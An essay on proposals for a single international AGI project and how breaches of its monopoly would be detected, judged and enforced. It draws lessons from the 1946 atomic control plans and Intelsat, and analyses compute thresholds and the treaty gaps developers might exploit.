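# Finding Breaches When Only One International Project May Build AGI

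## What are these proposals, and what does finding a breach mean in them?

Several proposals for governing advanced AI would have a group of states set up, fund and oversee an institution that trains the most capable AI systems. People often compare such a joint project to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Unlike CERN, however, most of the proposed projects would be the only ones allowed to do their work. As the research organisation Forethought observes in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the proposals generally require all frontier development, meaning work on the most capable models of the day, to happen inside the project. A proposal that combines a joint project with a ban on outside development is a monopoly design. Enforcing the ban requires someone to notice when a company or country breaks it, and someone with the authority to decide that a breach occurred.

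The project usually aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) reserves the term for systems that also do this work more cheaply than humans at any level of expertise, while Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, acknowledge that the term has no agreed definition.

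A prohibition written around such a loose phrase would be hard to enforce, so the proposals rely on something countable. Training an AI model means running an enormous number of arithmetic operations, called FLOPs, on specialised chips, and the total measures the size of the training run. A compute threshold is a limit on that total, above which nobody may train without permission. Hausenloy and colleagues base their limit on compute because chips are physical objects, large runs need vast quantities of them, cloud companies already track who uses how much, and more computing power has tended to mean a more capable model. They acknowledge that the threshold would have to come down over time, because better algorithms get the same capability out of fewer operations.

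Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so a thief who copies them gets the result of a very large training run without performing one or crossing the compute threshold.

### Why only one developer?

The main argument for a single project is that competing developers have a reason to skimp on safety, because a careful developer may lose to a quicker one. For this reason, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) reserves the riskiest AI it would still permit for a joint laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues describe a "safety tax", meaning that systems designed to be safe from the start would probably arrive later and sell less well, so an open market would favour unsafe ones. A developer with no rivals could accept these disadvantages.

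A developer with a clear lead could also pause more easily than one with a competitor close behind. Forethought's plan is meant for a period in which AI speeds up AI research itself, perhaps very sharply, and its author thinks that being able to pause then, even for a few months, could be hugely valuable. The author also expects a monopoly to make the weights easier to secure. Hausenloy and colleagues want constant oversight in a central facility where somebody can abort a training run, because dangerous abilities might appear during training, and testing only the finished model would then be too late.

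Forethought acknowledges drawbacks to a single project, including abuse of concentrated power and less innovation than regulated private companies would produce. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that diverse research groups would likely make faster progress on safety than a centralised effort. Larsen, Dean and colleagues (2026) also fear racing but reject a single project as the solution. In *AI 2040*, they propose delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040, while making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies catch up with the frontier.

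### Three designs

The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, is the simplest of these proposals. Hausenloy and colleagues propose a treaty, perhaps championed by the United States and China, that would set up the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. They favor one highly secure site in a country like Singapore, though they would consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories. Its sensitive systems would have no connection to outside networks, and its scientists would sign non-disclosure and non-compete agreements. MAGIC would start with models no more capable than existing ones and go further only after proving them safe. A moratorium would apply everywhere else. Signatory countries would order cloud companies to block training runs above a set threshold, and would check that the other signatories were enforcing the order. Work on narrow systems, such as those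 for medical imaging or fraud detection, could continue. Hausenloy and colleagues envision a few countries, including the United States, starting with national moratoria that would lead to the treaty.

In a design published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, Cass-Beggs and colleagues sort AI systems into four tiers of global risk and give a joint laboratory a monopoly over one of them. Systems with negligible risk need no common rules. Any developer may proceed with a system whose risk is manageable if it has a licence that meets common standards. Only the joint laboratory may develop and run systems whose risk is higher but still tolerable. No one, including the laboratory, may develop or run systems above that level until safety methods improve. Few models or none would fall in the laboratory's tier if progress is slow and methods of control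 work, but many of the most advanced would if progress is fast and control lags. The laboratory would sit beside a political council, a scientific commission, an agency that sets and monitors standards, and an adjudicator.

"Intelsat for AGI", Forethought's plan of January 2026, is named after the international organisation that set up the first global communications satellite network. Nine founding countries led by the United States would invest in the project, hold shares in it and hire one or more existing AI companies to build AGI. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leadership of every founder would have access to a kill switch. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the weights and split them among the founders, so that no single government could steal the model. Members would promise not to train above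 the threshold without the project's approval. A non-member that stays below the threshold and does not attack members would count as "in good standing" and receive a share of the profits, paid access to some of the models and a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. The author calls the plan work in progress and expects many specifics to be wrong.

No government had adopted a monopoly design by early December 2026. The nearest thing to a joint project was the European Future AI Initiative, which seven countries and the European Commission launched on 2 December. It is an open, non-profit laboratory that would work alongside Europe's existing AI companies, according to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). In September, 22 leaders and ministers signed the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which asks UN members to explore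 an institution that would set standards and enable verification. It does not propose one that would build AI. A day later, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States totally rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Xinhua reported in *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

### Four steps, and one suspected training run

Talk of "catching" a violator runs four things together:

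- A **rule** fixes what a party may not do.
- **Verification** is the gathering and checking of evidence on whether parties keep the rule.
- A **finding** is a formal decision, by a body with authority to make it, that a named party has or has not broken the rule.
- **Enforcement** is what happens to that party afterwards, or sometimes without any finding.

Inspectors can be certain of a breach and the deciding body can still decline to rule on it. A government can also punish a rival on mere suspicion.

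Suppose Country X never joined the project. Analysts in a member country notice a new data centre there with enough power for about 400,000 AI chips. It has drawn full power for 90 days, and they suspect a large training run. Forethought's draft treaty has some wording for each of the steps, so it is the first one to apply to this case.

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, then over ninety days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the chips together perform roughly 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, just over the draft's threshold of 10²⁷. X has not broken a promise, because it signed nothing. But to be in good standing under the draft, a country must "verifiably" not have tried to train above the threshold without permission. This condition refers to countries that have not "themselves" tried, so if a private company owns the data centre, X could argue that the state isn't responsible for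 the company's run. The draft doesn't address that argument.

The analysts' case is weakest on verification. They have seen a building and a power supply but not a training run, and the same chips could be serving a model to millions of customers. Even if it is a training run, the total depends on a guess about how heavily the chips are used. Halving that guess lowers the total to about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is under the threshold. Settling the matter would require closer inspection, and the draft names no inspectors for non-members. The word "verifiably" may put the burden of proof on X, in which case X could lose its standing just by refusing access. That is only one possible reading of the word, and a treaty would need to say more.

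Even if the evidence holds up, there is no finding until the members vote, because the draft counts whether a non-member is in good standing as a major decision. X keeps its benefits until then.

If the vote goes against X, it loses its share of the profits, its access to the models and the promises about its sovereignty, and members stop all AI-related trade with it. None of these penalties switches off the data centre. The draft lists "enforcement of Intelsat for AGI's agreements" as a separate major decision, so X might lose its standing in one vote and face the penalties only after a second.

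The other two designs would handle X differently.

| Step | MAGIC | CIGI joint laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | All advanced AI development outside MAGIC is illegal; signatories apply a compute threshold within their borders | Third-tier AI belongs in the laboratory alone; no state may allow AI of unacceptable risk where it has effective control |
| Verification | Signatories check one another, with closer tracking of chips in the long run | The agency monitors both states and firms |
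| Finding | No body named | The adjudicator provides findings |
| Enforcement | Signatories withhold chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment | The council decides on enforcement |

The gap in MAGIC's column is deliberate. Hausenloy and colleagues state in both the abstract and the conclusion that they do not address the specific rules needed to enforce a ban on large training runs, or the political feasibility of one. That is a fair limit for a short paper, but it leaves out most of what X would want to know. Their export controls would fall on non-signatories and on "non-compliant" signatories. Someone would have to decide that a signatory is non-compliant, and the paper doesn't specify who. X, as a non-signatory, would lose its chip supply whether or not it had trained anything, so no finding of a breach would be needed.

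CIGI's design separates the steps most clearly, assigning each of the last three to a different body. Whether any of this could reach X is a separate question. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let a core group of countries start the system, and they want it to apply to every country eventually. They say the monitoring and enforcement procedures need more development.

### What a monopoly changes

CIGI's text includes both a licensing system and a monopoly, so the two are easy to compare. In the second tier, an inspector deals with a developer who has applied for a licence, whose name and address are known, and who wants to keep the licence. The inspector checks the developer's conduct, including whether outside evaluators tested the model and whether security is good enough to keep determined hackers away from the weights.

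Governments have recently put their effort into this kind of oversight, which covers many developers. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (9 November 2026) commits six governments and a group of companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The signatories also declare that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a sole developer.

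In the next tier up, only the laboratory may work, so inspectors no longer ask how a developer behaves and must first ask whether anyone else is developing at all. They may have no suspect to start from, and anyone who is developing there has good reason to hide it. A company in X with flawless security and a team of outside evaluators would also breach the monopoly as surely as a reckless one, though none of the three texts draws this conclusion.

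The contrast is weaker where a project can grant exceptions. Forethought's draft lets a member train above the threshold if the project approves and can verify that the new model is not becoming able to meaningfully automate AI research. That amounts to a small licensing system inside the monopoly. Inspectors would know where to go for those runs, and would need to check what the developer was doing with its permission.

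## How did earlier international monopolies deal with rivals and violators?

Two earlier international bodies, one planned and one real, resemble the monopoly designs. In 1946 the United States proposed an authority that would own or run every dangerous atomic plant in the world, and the United Nations discussed it for more than three years without agreement. Intelsat, the satellite organisation that Forethought took as its model, required its members to follow a set procedure before launching a competitor. The atomic planners thought much harder about cheating because they were trying to stop anyone from secretly building a bomb.

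### An authority that owned the mines

Early in 1946 the new United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission, and a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants to work out what the United States should propose to the commission. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, chaired the consultants, who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

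The consultants first considered a treaty renouncing atomic weapons, verified by inspectors, but unanimously rejected it because peaceful and military work on atomic energy involve mostly the same steps. A reactor that generates power also produces plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. An inspector at a nationally owned plant would therefore have to determine what the operators intended to do with the plutonium.

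Inspection would take an enormous effort. Barnard and colleagues cite an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, a type of factory that enriches uranium. The inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else. They also feared that suspicion would grow, since a government that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a strong reason to start a secret programme of its own.

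Their alternative was an Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate the plants that made plutonium or enriched uranium. It alone would do research on atomic explosives. An activity counted as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into material that could explode, and building the weapon. Governments and companies could do the rest, some of it under licence. For example, they could run small research reactors on fuel leased from the Authority, which would first "denature" it by mixing in material that made it hard to use in a bomb.

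If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is illegal whatever its purpose, so inspectors don't have to wait for evidence of misuse. The consultants called the opening of such a mine a "red light". They admitted that a determined cheat might hide a single operation with camouflage or in a remote place, but they thought the whole chain from mine to bomb was too large, and many of its steps too peculiar, for anyone to conceal all of it.

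This is a good argument, but it works only if the treaty bans something inspectors can see. Uranium had few commercial uses in 1946, so a ban on private mining did little economic harm. Data centres have many uses, and the one in Country X would be legal under all three AI designs, which restrict training runs or risky systems that nobody can see from outside. In my reading, a treaty would get the red light of 1946 only by forbidding large clusters of AI chips outside the project, which would be far more expensive than the mining ban.

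The consultants also relied on uranium being the only source of atomic energy. They said control would be vastly more difficult if someone learned to get it from clay or iron. They expected rich uranium deposits to occur only under special geological conditions, so the Authority would have only a limited area to survey. But Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a history written for the US Congress, notes that uranium was later found in places where nobody had expected it in 1946.

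### Inspectors who also build

Barnard and colleagues had a second reason for giving development and policing to the same body. They thought a pure police force would soon fail to understand what it was inspecting, because nobody can search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were huge and used a great deal of power. The consultants thought this would probably always be true of such plants, but no law of nature guaranteed it. If a national laboratory found a compact method, inspectors who knew only Oak Ridge could fail to recognize a plant that used it. The Authority therefore had to make such discoveries first, and for the same reason it would have to study bombs.

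The consultants also doubted that able scientists would take a job that consisted of auditing and looking for bad faith, and they compared the likely applicants to the men who had joined the squads that enforced Prohibition. An Authority with its own laboratories could hire people to do research and also have them inspect. The consultants argued that an engineer who visits a licensed reactor to give useful advice would learn more than someone sent only to check it.

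A developer can also choose to work in ways that are easy to check. The Authority might leave a uranium deposit unmined because the ore would be hard to account for, or choose an enrichment method because it would reveal diversion sooner. This part of the argument concerns the Authority's own plants and doesn't depend on inspectors being cleverer than the people they inspect. Whether the expertise argument as a whole applies to AI is a separate question.

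All this would have made the Authority very powerful. It would have known more than any government about where to draw the line between safe and dangerous work, and it would have had a monopoly on the dangerous work. The consultants wanted a UN body, perhaps the Security Council, to oversee it roughly as congressional committees oversee American agencies. They left open which changes to the line the Authority could make alone and which would need approval from the UN or individual governments.

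The consultants were similarly tentative about suspicious sites that the Authority had no right to enter. The Authority might take a prima facie case, meaning evidence strong enough to call for an answer, to a body such as the International Court. If the evidence satisfied the Court, it might ask the government concerned to let the Authority in. The consultants thought this intruded little enough on sovereignty to be practical, but conceded that it raised many further questions. One obvious question is what would happen if the government refused.

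A government might also seize the Authority's plants on its territory. To protect against this, Barnard and colleagues wanted the charter to spread plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government took those within its borders, the others would have similar facilities within theirs and could arm themselves too. They did not expect guards to prevent a seizure, since any UN force would be little more than a token.

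The consultants proposed no punishments. According to Wu, James Conant, a member of Acheson's committee, had warned them at the outset that sanctions were a matter for the Security Council. In their discussions they assumed that a serious violation would probably mean war. One of them imagined a ruler of "Ruritania" who sends soldiers to throw out the Authority's staff and take over a plant. He would need about a year to produce a bomb, and in that time the other members would go to war with conventional weapons, with the plant as their first target. The Authority would therefore give governments about a year's warning, and they would have to decide how to respond.

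### Baruch's penalties

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan. Baruch thought an alarm was too little. In the speech known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), which he gave to the UN commission on 14 June, he kept the Authority and both arguments for it, although he replaced outright ownership of uranium deposits with a vaguer "dominion". Then he listed five offences for which the treaty should fix penalties in advance:

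- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
- illegally possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb;
- seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or licensed;
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work;
- setting up or running a dangerous project without a licence, or contrary to one.

The last offence is the most similar to unauthorised AI development. Like the others, it could in principle be established without proving that anyone planned a war. Baruch also suggested that the UN could punish individuals, on the principles the Allies were then applying to Nazi leaders at Nuremberg.

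The difficulty was deciding who would impose the penalties. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could act against a country only if all five great powers agreed, so any of them could veto action against itself or an ally. Baruch insisted that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He argued that a long debate about how to respond could use up all the warning time. A country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized a working plant might need twelve months, or much less if it had prepared in secret.

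A later American memorandum, which Wu describes, proposed that the Security Council decide how to respond to serious violations, with no veto. The Authority would make administrative decisions itself, and the Council could enforce the Authority's rulings on lesser matters as procedural questions, which were already exempt from the veto. The memorandum also suggested widening the definition of "armed attack" under Article 51 of the Charter, which recognises the right of self-defence, perhaps to include some preparations for an atomic attack. A state could then have used force against a suspected violator on its own judgement, before any international body had found a breach.

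On Baruch's own side, the Acheson and Lilienthal groups unanimously opposed writing sanctions into the plan, apparently because they thought them politically unworkable at the time. General Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz also questioned whether sanctions would be effective or acceptable. The United States had itself wanted the veto during the UN Charter negotiations, so that other countries could not order American forces into action.

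It is also unclear how much abolishing the veto would have achieved against the Soviet Union, the country the Americans had in mind. It would have produced a quicker and more legitimate finding. But if the Council had outvoted the Soviet Union and ordered it to give up a plant, someone would still have had to enforce the order, and enforcement against a great power would still have meant war.

### The Soviet reply

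Five days after Baruch's speech, Gromyko (1946) proposed the Soviet alternative in *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*, which reversed the order of steps in the American plan. States would first ban atomic weapons and, within three months, destroy the existing ones, all of which belonged to the United States. A system of supervision would follow.

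The Soviet proposal contained little on violations. Each government would pass laws to punish offenders, and a committee would study how to ensure compliance, including through sanctions. The Security Council veto would remain, so a great power accused of cheating could block the Council from acting against it.

Gromyko objected to more than the veto. As Wu recounts, he called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because it would let the control body interfere in a country's internal life, and he said the proposed inspections were incompatible with sovereignty. Moscow later accepted periodic inspection of declared plants but still refused to allow permanently stationed inspectors. Most of the commission rightly thought this inadequate, since it practically ignored undeclared plants, and a government would not declare a secret programme.

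In 1947 the Soviet delegation also proposed that the control body decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Wu sees this as an opportunity that the Americans failed to explore. It might have shifted the argument from the veto to the control body's own powers, a much less sensitive subject.

### What the UN majority wanted

The UN commission sent its first report to the Security Council on 31 December 1946, with ten of its twelve members in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The majority largely followed the American plan. According to a New York Herald Tribune article in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the proposed treaty would specify the violations and ensure swift punishment by banning any veto that would protect a wilful violator. The control agency would report serious violations to the member countries and the United Nations. The commission also wanted judicial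 or other processes to determine violations swiftly, which left open whether a court, the Security Council or somebody else would judge them.

The report's account of its own drafting (United Nations, 1946) helps to explain the gap. The commission had a legal committee whose tasks included working out how the control system would relate to the UN and eventually drafting a treaty. In August its parent committee agreed that the lawyers should not discuss their list of topics until they heard more, while the scientists and the people designing safeguards went ahead. By mid-December the scientists and safeguards designers had a draft on the diversion of material and on secret plants, but had given the seizure of plants only preliminary consideration.

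The second report, of September 1947, went further on how inspectors would get into suspicious places. Wu counts 21 proposals on inspections and surveys, six of them about secret activities. The proposals included search warrants, which a national or international court or official would issue if the agency showed probable or reasonable cause. A warrant was firmer than the request the consultants had imagined a year earlier. It also meant that a judge could find enough evidence to justify a search without finding that anyone had broken the treaty. Ten members approved the report and the Soviet Union voted against it. The Security Council, busy with Palestine and with India and Pakistan, put it aside for the time being.

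In 1948 the UN Atomic Energy Commission's third report declared an impasse. The Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution to approve all three of the commission's reports. The General Assembly then endorsed the majority plan in a nonbinding resolution, by 40 votes to 6 with 4 abstentions. The talks stopped in November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

### Why the talks failed

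The two governments could not agree on punishment or on who would give up what first. The United States would keep its bombs until international control was working, but it never defined what would count as working. Until then, the Soviet Union would have to admit foreign managers and inspectors while its rival kept the world's only atomic weapons. The Americans also tested a bomb at Bikini less than a month after the talks opened, which Wu thinks may well have cast doubt on their promises.

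Wu faults the Americans for designing a system that would work technically and giving little thought to whether Moscow could accept it. They also thought they had time, because American estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb ran from 5 to 25 years. The longer estimates made it easier to hold out for every detail of the plan, but the Soviets built one about three years after the talks began.

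A more flexible American position might still have failed. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and Molotov followed the negotiations carefully but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible, or even desirable. If so, different terms on warrants or vetoes would not have saved the plan.

No government ever put the Authority into operation, so its failure is poor evidence about whether it would have caught cheats. The red light and the expert inspector were never tested. The talks are better evidence about why a country might refuse to join. The Soviet Union had good reason to believe that it could soon build its own bomb, and under the plan it would have had to stop while the United States kept its lead for an unspecified time. Any AI monopoly led by the country with the best models would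 face the same complaint from a capable rival.

### Intelsat and the right to compete

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a monopoly that governments did create. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and manage a global system of communications satellites. Their interim agreements banned separate regional systems. The United States wanted to keep that ban in the permanent agreements but lost the negotiation. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, still referred to a single global system but included a procedure for setting up others.

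Article XIV(d) of the 1971 agreement set out the main procedure. A member planning a separate system for international public telecommunications first had to supply the relevant information and consult the Assembly of Parties, in which each member government had one vote. The Assembly then gave findings on whether the new satellites would be technically compatible with Intelsat's use of radio frequencies and orbital positions, and whether they would cause "significant economic harm" to Intelsat's system. The agreement allowed six months for the process.

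Intelsat's findings under Article XIV(d) were recommendations. A member that skipped the consultation would have broken the agreement, but one that consulted and then ignored the advice could reasonably argue that it had not. Intelsat therefore had the right to hear about competitors in advance and comment on them, but not to refuse them permission.

The voting rule also mattered. On Intelsat's first governing committee, each member's votes depended on its usage, and the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the total. In the Assembly every member had one vote, so the largest owner had no more formal say over a proposed rival than the smallest. Every government there had a stake in Intelsat, and so a conflict of interest when judging a competitor. Some also wanted their own satellites, which gave them a reason to be lenient.

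The United States, which had once argued for the monopoly, opened it to competition in the 1980s. In November 1984 President Reagan determined that separate American international satellite systems were required in the national interest, before the Assembly had considered any particular one. The Federal Communications Commission began to approve applicants conditionally the following year. The government kept them out of ordinary public telephone traffic, Intelsat's core business, and required each to find a foreign partner country and complete the Article XIV(d) consultation. One of them, PanAmSat, launched its first satellite in 1988.

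Regional systems such as Eutelsat and Arabsat were competing with Intelsat in the same decade, and fibre-optic cables took much of its telephone business in the 1990s. This competition was largely permitted. Forethought attributes Intelsat's privatisation in 2001 to the competition and to the United States losing its reason for supporting the organisation when the Cold War ended.

Intelsat shows that members of an international monopoly can agree on a test for outside projects, set a deadline and apply the test to one another. But the test was about interference and lost revenue. Applicants had little reason to hide because they wanted customers and clear radio frequencies, and others could track their satellites once they were in orbit. If the Assembly was too lenient, Intelsat lost money but had years to cut its prices or find other business. Mistakenly clearing a dangerous AI system might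 leave no time to respond. Military satellites, the closest thing to a security threat in Intelsat's case, were in separate systems that governments ran for themselves.

The duty to consult also applied only to members. The Soviet Union stayed outside Intelsat and launched its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971 without having to consult anyone. Intelsat could tolerate this because Intersputnik stayed small and did not harm Intelsat's own network. If an AI monopoly copied Article XIV(d), Country X would likewise have no duty to consult, and the members would have much more reason to worry about what it was building.

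## What development outside the project would be forbidden?

Whether Country X has broken a rule depends on what the treaty forbids, and the proposals differ widely on this. Forethought's limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. CIGI's design goes by how dangerous a system seems to be rather than by a fixed number.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a figure they chose with the frontier models of 2023 in mind. A footnote adds an option with two limits, in which runs above a "Frontier Threshold" would need national oversight and the treaty would by default prohibit runs above a higher "Horizon Threshold".

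Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, develops this option into a fuller scheme. The paper, originally written as advice for Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, keeps 10²⁴ FLOP as its "moratorium threshold", above which only MAGIC could train. Between that and a lower "danger threshold", for which the paper gives no number, a company could train a system if it convinced a MAGIC-certified regulator that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. It might have to show, for example, that the system could not deceive people on its own initiative. Miotti concedes that AI experts do not know how to demonstrate this kind of safety. A strict regulator would therefore have to refuse every application, so the ban would in effect start at the danger threshold.

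Forethought describes its ban in three ways. In the plan's summary, members ban "all frontier training runs" outside the project. In the detailed proposal, they stop training frontier models "for AI R&D". In the draft treaty, they may not train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's approval. A company that trained the world's best model with 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP would violate the ban in the summary but not the one in the treaty. The treaty wording would presumably prevail.

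Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose that a scientific commission assess how much risk each type of system poses, using tests of dangerous capabilities and proxies such as training compute. Political representatives on the council would decide how much risk belongs in each tier.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence everywhere, with no joint project to carry on the work. Although this is not a monopoly design, it is useful here because its definitions are much more detailed than those in the monopoly proposals.

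| Design | Forbidden outside the project | Allowed with permission or oversight | Left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, 2023 paper | Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | Optional band below the ban | Smaller runs |
| MAGIC, two-threshold scheme | Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | Runs above an unspecified danger threshold | Smaller runs |
| Intelsat for AGI | Runs above 10²⁷ FLOP without approval | Runs above 10²⁷ FLOP that cannot yield an automated AI researcher | Smaller runs |
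| CIGI | Systems whose risk is more than "manageable" | Systems with manageable risk | Systems with negligible risk |
| MIRI draft (no project) | Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP; further training of older models above 10²³ | Runs above 10²² FLOP | Smaller runs |

The figures in such proposals can change quickly. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the limits in several plans. One of them, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and others, 2025), bans runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and requires a licence above 10²⁵. Its threshold for a ban is a thousand times that in *Taking control*.

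### What the limits mean in chips

The Country X example assumed a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of the top speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. In 100 days (8.64 million seconds), such a chip performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations, so a developer would need about 290 of them to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and about 290,000 to reach 10²⁷.

Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for 16 H100s. At that price, 290 chips cost about $9 million and 290,000 cost about $9 billion. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably find data centres with at least 10,000 H100s, which draw about 10 megawatts, but may miss smaller ones. A 100-chip site fits in a shipping container, and a 1,000-chip site has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket. A developer could therefore break MAGIC's limit in an ordinary-looking building.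 Breaking Forethought's limit in 100 days at a single site would take a facility about 30 times the size of the smallest that satellites can reliably find.

A developer could use fewer chips for longer. Ten thousand chips would take about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP but about 290 days to reach 10²⁶. A developer could therefore break any limit below 10²⁶ within a year at a site that satellites might miss.

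For a large data centre, however, a low limit makes the case simpler. Country X's 400,000 chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two hours. The analysts would still have to show that X was training a model, but they would no longer need to estimate how heavily X used the chips.

MAGIC's ban would stop many companies from repeating training runs they have already done, while Forethought's would not forbid any publicly known run so far. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 500 times MAGIC's limit and half of Forethought's. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded MAGIC's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025.

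This may already be out of date, because Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and Epoch AI finds that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year. Someone may have passed 10²⁷ FLOP without publishing the figure. The Anthropic–Amazon data centre at New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about six weeks on the same assumptions. It used to be the largest, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* ranked SpaceX's Colossus 2 first in November 2026.

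### Ways around a compute limit

A fixed compute limit allows more capable models as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that rate has held, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP now achieves what took about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP three years ago, which is in the range Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

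All these proposals allow their limits to be revised, and in MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI the project itself would revise the limit. But lowering the limit makes breaches harder to detect. To keep pace with the threefold trend, Forethought's limit would have to fall to about 10²⁶ within roughly two years, and a developer with 10,000 chips could then exceed it in under a year. The monopoly proposals also don't explain what happens to a run that is legal when it starts but over a new, lower limit when it ends. A treaty could settle this by applying the limit in force on the starting date, though a long run might then finish well above the level the project considers safe by that point.

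Growing budgets create the opposite pressure, to loosen the limit. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a central projection of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If the project kept its limit low while the rest of the industry grew, more and more developers would ask for exceptions.

**Split training.** Thirty sites with just under 10,000 chips each could together reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. Splitting a run across sites would not make it legal, since the limits apply to the total. But Hausenloy and colleagues would have cloud companies block oversized runs, and two companies that each hosted half of one might both see a run of permitted size. Forethought's draft has no rule for a run shared between Country X and a neighbour, so it is unclear whether both would lose their good standing. MIRI's draft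 handles split training best because it treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are, and forbids owners to split up or move chips to avoid monitoring. Using several sites would not prove evasion, however, since developers might spread training over more clusters simply to keep scaling up, as Epoch AI notes.

**Further training.** Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and later adds another 2 × 10²⁶. Neither run exceeds Forethought's limit, but the model's total does. Forethought's draft forbids members to "train" a model above the threshold, which could mean in a single run or in total. MAGIC's limit applies to each training run, so on a literal reading a company could take a published model that had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP and add almost 10²⁴ more. MIRI's draft closes most of this gap with a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for models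 that existed before the treaty. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* has the broadest definition, which counts data preparation, fine-tuning and the computation behind any earlier AI models that contributed. That definition would cover the company's second run, but inspectors would have to reconstruct the model's whole history.

Developers can also give a finished model more computing time for each problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists this as one of four ways to get frontier capabilities while staying under a training limit, and finds that no existing threshold law imposes a duty on developers who do it. CIGI's rule could cover it, because its top tiers also restrict the use of a system.

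**Stolen weights.** Running a stolen copy of the project's model involves no training, but under CIGI's design it would still be a breach if the model belonged in the laboratory's tier. Under Forethought's design, a non-member loses its good standing if it carries out cyber attacks or "other aggressive action" against members. This covers a government that steals the weights by hacking, but less clearly one that buys them from someone else. The project would own the intellectual property and could complain of theft, but that is a different charge from unauthorised development. Hausenloy and colleagues want to prevent models from spreading outside MAGIC, but neither of the MAGIC papers has a specific rule on possessing or running stolen weights.

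**Research that uses little compute.** A small team might find a method that lets later training runs use much less compute. MIRI's draft is the only one of these treaties that covers such research in detail. It restricts research that would greatly improve general-purpose AI, cut the compute needed to build it, or let people train it outside monitored facilities, while allowing work on applications such as medical diagnosis. The MAGIC papers and Forethought's draft limit training runs and would not restrict the team's research. CIGI's tiers would apply to a dangerous system that the team built, however small, but apparently not to the method. This is a serious omission in a monopoly design, because a limit on training runs works only if nobody outside the project finds a way to build AGI while staying under it.

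### Counting and judging

Compute limits are popular despite these problems because a developer can estimate how much compute a training run will use before starting it, and a tribunal can later check the total against the limit. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained.

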